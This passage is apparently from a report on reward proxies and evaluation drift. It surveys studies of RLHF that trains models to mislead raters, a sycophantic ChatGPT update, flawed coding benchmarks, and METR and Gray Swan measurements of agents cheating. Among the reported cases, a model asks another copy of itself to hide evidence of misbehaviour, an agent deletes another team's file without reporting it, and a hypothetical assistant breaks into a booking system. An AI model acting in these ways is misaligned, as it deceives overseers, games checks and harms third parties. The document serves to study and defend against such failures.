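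Two of the warning tools were also flawed. One scored how lawyerly a response looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length. Because the proxy rewarded length, the score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and no longer distinguished one response from another. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must not share features with the reward it monitors. The other tool checked whether citations were plausible, but for a case name it required only that each party's name have at least three characters. It passed all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's responses to the smaller held-out set, including five mentions of a "Boxx v. Long".

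## When feedback and tests stop meaning what they meant

Developers often discover a bad reward by comparing it with something they trust more, such as an expert's judgement or a set of software tests. But those checks are also proxies for the target, and they can become less reliable as the model changes. A rater's approval or a passed test may be good evidence about one version of a model but poor evidence about the next. The target can also change as people revise what they want, sometimes because the system they are judging has influenced them.

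### Raters who approve more wrong answers

In RLHF, a person's approval is meant to show that an answer is good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes approval a worse guide. It used two tasks with known right answers, so that approval (Y) could be compared with correctness (Y*). In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle had an average of 34 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output, and a program was correct if it passed all of them.

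The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters on rewards that resembled ordinary feedback. For the reading task, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and another fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each time, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its puzzle. This reward correlated with human judgements at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's judgements and another's.

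Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, could run the programs on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
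|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. The reading task offered two answers, and after the model was trained on the first reward, readers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

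The evaluators hadn't become careless, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each case, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues used correctness itself as the reward, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often, so the likely cause is the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning in general.

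Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own few tests, which the incorrect programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

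Whether this is a measurement shift depends on what counts as the input. If X is only the question, P(Y|Y*,X) changed, because people approved wrong answers to the same questions more often. If X also includes the model's response, people may have judged each response as they would have before, in which case the change is a policy-induced covariate shift. Either way, developers can't keep using the old error rates. Suppose half of all programs are correct and people approve 70% of the correct ones. With the false approval rates in the table, total approval would rise from 50% to 59%, while the share of approved programs that are correct would fall from 70% to 59%.

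Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity to find the wrong programs. A similar detector had an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the model from this experiment, the method did little better than guessing. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception is therefore weak evidence that a detector will find deception that nobody intended.

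The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to ordinary practice, because developers widely use that kind of feedback. The programming result is less relevant, because the researchers designed the reward to be as shallow as a hurried check. All the models were small, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors. The judges were also wrong in more than 40% of the reading cases before any training, so their approval was already a weak signal.

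### An update that passed its user tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added users' thumbs ratings to the model's reward. OpenAI had found the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. But the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers'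 unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was less independent of the training reward than it seemed. OpenAI judges these tests partly by users' thumbs ratings and by which of two replies they prefer. If users rate flattering replies higher, flattery would raise both the training reward and the test result. The testers' vague impression was more informative because it didn't depend on users' ratings.

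By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen even if nobody rates any reply differently. Suppose developers combine a main score with a predicted thumbs rating:

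combined score = (1 − w) · (main score) + w · (predicted rating)

An honest reply has a main score of 1 and a predicted rating of 0.6, while a flattering one has 0.7 and 1. If the rating's weight, w, is 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.92 to 0.76. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.85 to 0.80. The ratings measure the same thing in both cases, but the second system relies on them for more than they can measure. OpenAI published no weights or separate tests of each change, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed.

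OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant but regret the advice a year later, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given right away can't record that regret.

A fault like this can also pass from one model to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on those models' outputs, until several models mentioned creatures far too often. Excessive agreement would be much harder to notice than excessive mentions of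 goblins, especially for a developer who used the previous model as the reference for normal behaviour.

### Criteria that form during grading

A company might replace its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with trained graders and written criteria, but the graders' standards can still change. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe a problem they call "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen, so no one could have written them all down beforehand.

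Suppose an employee grades 200 of the support assistant's replies and passes 80 of the first 100. The next reply promises a refund the company doesn't offer. From then on, the employee fails every reply containing a promise they can't confirm, and passes only 70 of the second 100. If the second 100 came from a new version of the assistant, the company would conclude that the new version was worse. Grading the two versions in a random order would make the comparison fairer. But a reward model fitted to these grades would still learn from contradictory examples, because the same reply could pass before the employee saw the false refund promise and fail afterward.

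To measure the drift, the employee could grade the first 100 again. If only 71 now pass, nearly all of the apparent decline came from the change in grading.

If the company always wanted accurate promises but forgot to list them, the target is unchanged and the measurement has improved. If the company used to accept vague promises but has decided against them, the target has changed. The grades look the same in both cases, and the employee may not know which is true.

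Automatic grading has the same problem. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks and align them with their own grades. They point out that checks generated by a language model inherit the faults of the models they evaluate, so people have to validate them. If those people's criteria are still forming, a check that matched their grades last month may no longer match them.

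### Preferences that the system can change

A grader who notices false promises has learned something about the replies. A system can also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a mathematical description of this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function scores every step. The paper instead uses a family of them:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

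The reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′ depends on the preferences θ of the person judging it. These preferences can change over time, and the system's actions can influence them. The same step can therefore be good by a person's old preferences and bad by their new ones.

Suppose a customer wants quick answers. They value a week of brief replies at 1 and a week of long daily chats at −1. The assistant chats at length anyway, and after one week the customer has come to enjoy the chats and values each further week of them at 3. The total value of ten weeks of chats depends on which of the customer's preferences we use to calculate it.

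| Preferences used to judge the ten weeks | Brief replies | Daily chats |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's at the start | 10 | −10 |
| The customer's in each week | 10 | 26 |
| The customer's at the end | 10 | 30 |

Training on ratings as they come in resembles the second row, so it would favour the assistant that changes the customer. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically encourage this kind of questionable influence.

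Judging influence by the customer's initial preferences would prevent the manipulation, but it would also count against a tutor who leads a reluctant student to enjoy mathematics. The student's numbers could be identical to the customer's, so we can't use them to tell education from manipulation. Using the final preferences is too permissive, because it would justify any influence that succeeded. A ban on all influence would leave an assistant with very little it could say. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

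An audit doesn't settle this. If the company phones the customer after ten weeks, the customer will sincerely say that they like the chats. Wen and colleagues could show that their readers were mistaken because the reading questions had an answer key. There is no answer key for a change in preferences, so the developers have to decide whose preferences define Y*, and from what date. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't show how often real systems change people in this way.

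### Coding tests that reject working code

Automated tests seem to avoid these difficulties, because a test can't be flattered and has no preferences to change. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from real open-source software. A model receives the code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch (a change to the code). One group of tests then checks that the patch fixes the problem, and another checks that it hasn't broken anything else. Epoch AI, a research organisation, was once confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

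OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after trying to remove impossible tasks from SWE-bench. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommended that developers stop using it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. It audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions.

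A test can be too strict if it checks details that the problem description didn't mention. For example, a description might ask for an error message when a user enters an impossible date, while the test accepts only the exact wording that the original programmer chose.

These tests were faulty from the beginning, but the faults mattered less when models were weak. Suppose 16.4% of tasks have tests that reject working solutions. If a model scores 30%, those tasks can account for at most 23% of its failures. If it scores 80.9%, they could account for 86%. As with the pollution sensors, the same reading now means something different, because a failed test is much poorer evidence of a weak patch at the higher score.

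OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. This is a true measurement shift, because the exposure makes a model more likely to pass without making it better at new problems. The resulting rise in scores can combine with the opposite effect of overly strict tests. When a test rejects most reasonable solutions, a model that passes may have remembered the original one.

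OpenAI suggested a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and later audited that too. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The 16% for Verified isn't directly comparable, because it counts only faults in the tasks that models often failed. OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, though its finding about training data casts doubt on their successes as well.

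### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Tests can also accept patches that aren't good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide which proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) go into a project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

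Maintainers can be inconsistent and might reject a good patch, so METR also had them review human-written patches and used the results to adjust for this. For instance, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human patches and 35% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, the adjusted rate for the AI patches would be 50%. The actual adjusted rate was also about half. According to a daily.dev summary, the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates was 24 percentage points. Some rejected patches were poorly written, some broke other code, and some failed to do their main job.

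A programmer who contributes to a project usually wants the maintainers to accept the work, so they try to make it readable and consistent with the rest of the code. When their patch passes the tests, that is evidence of these qualities too, even though the tests don't measure them. Training a model to pass tests doesn't reward these qualities, so a pass may be weaker evidence of them in a model's patch. This would explain the gap, but METR's comparison doesn't test this explanation.

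METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human programmers routinely revise their work after review. The agents were also released between mid-2024 and late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The comparison is still a warning to anyone choosing a reward that "passes the tests" and "is worth adding to the project" can be quite different targets.

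### Three scores for one model

A model can also pass a test by cheating, and then the result depends on how evaluators count the attempt. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

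| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The first is less than a twentieth of the last, although the model's behaviour is the same in both.

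Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators drop the tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon would therefore be below, about, or above 50 hours, respectively.

Leaving out the doubtful cases could make the estimate too high. A model may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve, in which case the remaining tasks would be unusually easy for it. In METR's data, excluding them also removed every result for several of the most informative long tasks.

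The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the target. A company that wants finished software should count cheating as failure, regardless of what the model could have done honestly. For someone assessing dangerous capabilities, the same rule may understate what the model could do if it tried. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

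The wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. In one comparison in MIRI's report, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the designer likely intended. A rate measured under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs and monitors catch 90% of the cases, so the recorded rate is 18%. If the next version's recorded rate is 6%, it may be cheating in about 7% of runs, with monitors still catching 90% of cases, or it may still be cheating in 20%, with monitors catching only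 30%. There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

### Whether cheating on tests spreads

A flawed test would do limited damage if the model cheated only on that test, but the damage could be much wider if the model had learned a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. OpenAI calls this habit "reward-seeking", whether the grader is used in training, testing or deployment. A reward-seeking model might do well on every check but behave differently when it does not detect a grader, so passing several checks would be little better evidence of how it behaves ungraded than passing one.

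In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that learning to hack rewards can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how they gave a model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model went on to deceive people and sabotage work, which it had not been trained to do. A review of the research in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* says the effect was strong in all of Anthropic's evaluations, which also covered cooperation with malicious people.

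The hints make the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary training, where nobody deliberately teaches a model how to cheat. The review comes from a study that used only reinforcement learning and, as its title indicates, found reward hacking without such extreme misbehaviour. The review also lists earlier work by Betley and others, in which training models on examples of insecure code made them give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. That work didn't use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show the effects of training with rewards. Developers can't safely assume either way whether a model that cheats on code will also lie elsewhere, so they have to test for that separately.

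### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

By late 2026, an outside company, Gray Swan, was publishing such tests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent can cheat by tampering with the scorer, by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It achieved this measurable result by deleting a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

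Gray Swan's page gives a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the rates for several other models.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
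| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to come from one or two unusual scenarios. Small differences are less informative. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, so one scenario could account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% could mean occasional cheating in every scenario or constant cheating in two, which would call for different precautions. The two Google models also show that a model's developer is a poor guide to its behavior.

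The rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat in everyday work, because that depends on how closely the work resembles the scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. This makes it more independent of the developers than METR was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for models to pass from memory, as they could on SWE-bench Verified.

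## Matching the correction to the change

Once an audit has shown what changed, the company has to choose a correction that fits, because a correction that suits one kind of change can be useless or harmful for another.

### A decision procedure

The developers should start from an audit sample of current cases or, for a reward, of the current policy's responses. They can then work through the possible changes in this order:

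1. If the target has changed, write it down again, then relabel the old cases or discard them.
2. If the measurement has changed, relabel the affected cases with a better measurement, or replace the label.
3. If outcomes have become more or less frequent but each one still produces the same inputs, give each class of outcome a new weight.
4. If the inputs have changed but their relation to the outcome hasn't, give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, or collect labels on the new inputs. For a reward model, the new inputs are the current policy's responses.
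5. If the cause is still unknown, limit how strongly training optimises the reward, or go back to an earlier version, while the audits continue.

The developers should address the target first, because reweighting does not fix labels that record the wrong thing. When several things have changed, they may need more than one correction. They should then test the result on new audit cases, because a correction can look good on the cases that led them to it.

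| Correction | Main cost | What happens if the cause was something else |
|---|---|---|
| Write the target again | Old labels may become useless | The company changes its goal to suit a faulty label |
| Relabel or replace the label | Auditors' time, and delay | The new labels mostly match the old ones, and the effort is wasted |
| Reweight classes | Less precise estimates | More generous ratings look like more solved problems |
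| Reweight old inputs | Less precise estimates | The model keeps learning from labels that have lost their old meaning |
| Collect labels on new inputs | Money and delay | A faulty measurement produces more faulty labels |
| Limit optimisation | Some real improvement | The fault stays in place, though it does less damage |

For a reward model, new labels can be far more informative than reweighted old ones. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates flattery, flattering responses were rare at first but common after heavy optimisation. Comparisons of the newer responses would therefore give the model many more examples from which to learn that flattery is bad, provided that the people comparing them can recognise it.

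### More ratings from people who are already misled

Collecting more ratings corrects only the errors in a reward that come from having too few. Ten times as many ratings would give a more precise estimate of the support assistant's thumbs-up rate, but they wouldn't measure how many problems it solves.

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, describes a hypothetical assistant that a user asks to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a booking and gives a thumbs-up. Other users who saw only the booking would do the same, so training on a thousand more of these ratings would further reinforce the break-in.

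Asking several people about each answer can even make matters worse, because a majority vote helps only when most readers can see the error. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, people approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. If each reader independently had those chances of approving a particular wrong answer, a majority vote of 11 readers would lower the chance of approval from 41% to 27% before training, but raise it from 65% to 85% afterwards.

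To catch the error, the readers would need help such as more time, the full set of tests or an answer key. That changes the measurement and usually costs more per answer than another quick rating, so a company with a fixed budget may do better with 500 careful judgements than with 10,000 hurried ones.

### Predicting a slow outcome with help from a fast one

A proxy can be useful even when the company has records of the target, because those records may be old. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies this problem in the placement of asylum seekers. Officials want to send people to regions where they will find work, but two-year employment records exist only for people who arrived at least two years ago. One-year records include more recent arrivals.

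Let Y* be the two-year outcome, Y the one-year outcome and X a person's background. "Old" arrivals have both outcomes on record, and "recent" ones have only the first. Bansak and colleagues compare three predictions for someone who arrives today:

standard: average of Y* given X, among old arrivals

proxy: average of Y given X, among recent arrivals

hybrid: average, among recent arrivals with the same X, of the Y* that the old records predict from Y and X

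Suppose 30% of engineers among the old arrivals had a job after one year. Of those, 80% had one after two years, compared with 10% of the rest. The standard prediction for a new engineer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. Among recent arrivals, 50% of engineers had a job after one year, so the proxy prediction is 50%. The hybrid combines the new one-year rate with the old link between the two outcomes and predicts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%.

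Bansak and colleagues model change as the sum of many small random shifts that don't build up in one direction. If k is the strength of the shift between the old and recent periods, the average squared errors are approximately

standard: k · (variance of Y* left unexplained by X) + K

hybrid: k · (variance of Y* left unexplained by X and Y) + K

proxy: D + k · (variance of Y* − Y left unexplained by X) + K

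K is the error from changes since the recent period, which no method can avoid. D is the average squared gap between the predicted target and the predicted proxy, and it remains even if nothing shifts. The hybrid does at least as well as the standard method because knowing Y as well as X can't increase the unexplained variance. But with limited data and a very small shift, one of the simpler methods can have lower error.

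They tested this on 3,033 pupils from a study of class sizes in Tennessee. The target was a pupil's second-grade test score, and the four proxies ranged from kindergarten attendance (correlation with the target of 0.18) to the first-grade test score (0.81). The researchers created shifts by shuffling pupils' background details. At every level of shift, the hybrid roughly matched or beat the better of the other two methods. With a proxy correlated at 0.72 and over half the records shuffled, it explained more than twice as much of the variation in scores as the standard method. At the highest levels of shift, no method learned anything useful.

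The asylum data came from the Netherlands and covered about 46,000 people. The target was the share of the first two years that a person spent in work, and the proxy was the same share for the first year. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in predictions for people who arrived in the summer of 2018.

| Data | Standard | Proxy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual records | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
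| Proxy weakened by shuffling half the one-year outcomes | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Shift increased by shuffling half the older background details | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

On the actual records, the hybrid method's error was 25% lower than the standard method's and 20% lower than the proxy method's. When the proxy was only weakly linked to the target, the proxy method's error was 35% higher than that of the old two-year records. Better predictions also led to better placements on the actual records, although the hybrid method's estimated gain in employment was only slightly larger than the proxy method's.

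The asylum test was favourable to the method because the first year makes up half of the two-year outcome. The researchers also had to compare the predictions with estimates from a model fitted to later data, since nobody can observe how one person would have fared in all 35 regions. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if an unusual year, such as a pandemic year, falls between two similar ones, or if a new technology makes all old records irrelevant.

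The hybrid also assumes that the proxy still relates to the outcome as it did before. It would use the old link between ratings and outcomes, together with the new thumbs-up rate of 69%, to estimate that the support assistant solves 65% of problems, whatever the true figure. It therefore can't replace a new audit when the measurement may have changed.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward can be right for every situation its designer considered and wrong for a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she penalises crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and if it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through.

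Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, rather than as a definition of it. The evidence applies only to the environments she had in mind. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour where there is no lava, so her leaving lava out of the written reward is not evidence that she prefers either one.

The method first needs a likelihood, the probability that Alice would write a given reward if her true reward were w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she usually writes rewards that work well in the training environment:

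P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β · average of w·φ(ξ) over the robot's routes ξ in training)

The routes ξ are those the robot would take if it followed the written reward. φ(ξ) counts the features of a route, such as grass squares crossed, and w gives the true value of each feature. A larger β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

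P(w | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | w) · P(w)

Suppose the training environment has two routes, one over grass and one over dirt. If Alice dislikes grass, the dirt route is worth 3 points more to her. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worth 2 points less because it is longer. She can write a reward that sends the robot along either route. With β = 1, she would choose the dirt route with probability e³/(e³ + 1) = 95% in the first case and 1/(1 + e²) = 12% in the second. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand and her written reward favours dirt, the probability that she dislikes grass rises to 89%, while the probability that she dislikes lava stays the same.

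The robot then plans cautiously. In a simple version, it draws a set of plausible true rewards and picks the route whose worst score among them is highest:

choose ξ to maximise the minimum over plausible w of w·φ(ξ)

Suppose a shortcut through lava gains 4 points if lava is harmless and loses 100 if it isn't. At worst, the shortcut loses 100 points and the detour misses out on 4, so the robot takes the detour. It would still follow Alice's preference for dirt in the ordinary environment, where the plausible rewards mostly agree.

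The exact calculation is slow because, to find out how surprising Alice's reward is, the robot has to compare it with every other reward she might have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. One approximation compares it with only a random sample of alternatives. Another solves the training environment once with the written reward and treats the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

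Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of grass, dirt, targets and, in the test environments only, lava. In the easier versions the robot could identify each type of terrain directly, while in the harder ones it received only raw observations and had no lava detector. They also tested a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed throughout training and Alice's reward relied on one of them. In the test, some squares looked like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. They report that the method substantially outperformed literal interpretation of the reward.

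These are small artificial worlds, and the rewards are weighted sums of features. The method also misses opportunities in exchange for safety, since a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would avoid a harmless red carpet for the same reason. A support assistant built this way might pass too many new kinds of question to staff.

Two later papers collect more evidence from the designer, which should reduce the need for caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare reward functions, and they choose the comparisons that will reveal the most about the true reward. They report substantially better results than the original method in test environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines them into one. This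 is easier than finding a single reward that works in every environment.

None of these methods can correct evidence that is already wrong in the training environment. Dragan, who also worked on inverse reward design, recommends keeping models uncertain about the reward. She says this deals with spurious correlations, such as a link between emojis and good answers, but not with systematically biased feedback. If customers reward flattery in familiar conversations, even perfect inference from their ratings will lead to the conclusion that they want flattery.

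### How far a KL penalty can help

When the cause of a fault is unknown, developers can at least keep the policy close to one whose behaviour they have checked. The usual tool is the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ)

The earlier example, in which rare flattering responses have a proxy score of 2 and good ones only 1, shows what this can achieve.

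| Weight of the penalty, τ | Good responses | Flattering responses | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 30% | 1% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 41% | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.65 | 61% | 9% | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 64% | −0.29 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the possible improvement, while a weak one leads to mostly flattering responses. The best setting reaches about half the true value of a policy that always gives good responses. Developers can't find that setting from the proxy score, because the score keeps rising throughout the table as the penalty weakens.

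The penalty can fail more completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse a proxy reward equal to the true value plus an error. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from it. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies may be no better than the original.

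A policy can raise its average score even if it very rarely gives a response with an enormous error. If it gives a response scoring above t with probability 10/t, its average score rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the original chance of such a score is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Score, t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
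|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep reducing its penalty without losing reward by making its hacks rarer and more extreme. With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10.

Many developers adjust the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen level. Kwa and colleagues think that with heavy-tailed errors this would probably bring the true value close to the original policy's. Once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare hacks more extreme, and it loses little by letting ordinary responses get worse. This argument is based on a toy model, but they prove a similar result for optimisation that keeps only responses above a threshold score. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the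 average true value of those responses returns to its starting point as the threshold rises.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true value arbitrarily high. Flattery doesn't contradict this theorem, because the reward model makes flattery errors only on the worst responses, so the errors aren't independent of the true value.

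To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined open reward models. When they used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked light-tailed, but the evidence from random token strings was less clear for Starling. They then searched for strings that Starling scored very highly. A policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original but an average reward less than 0.03 higher, so this was a very inefficient route to reward hacking.

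Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and two reward models are a small sample. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but then all responses that would have scored above the cap get the same reward. A cap wouldn't stop flattery in the earlier example, where no score is above 2.

### A chi-squared penalty and its guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and others, replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. For a single prompt, this is

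χ² = Σ π(a)² / π_ref(a) − 1

The KL and χ² penalties treat rare responses differently. If a policy goes from 94% good and 6% flattering responses to half of each, its KL divergence from the original policy rises from 1.2 to 2.2, while its χ² divergence rises from 2.3 to 24.8. For an agent that acts over many steps, the method compares how often each policy reaches each situation and acts in it, because a few different actions can lead to completely different situations.

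Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of c among the original policy's responses. If we measure both as standard deviations from their averages, then

proxy = c · true + √(1 − c²) · error

where the error has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with the true reward under the original policy. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how far a new policy can raise the average error to √χ². The rise in true reward is therefore at least

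(rise in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²)) / c

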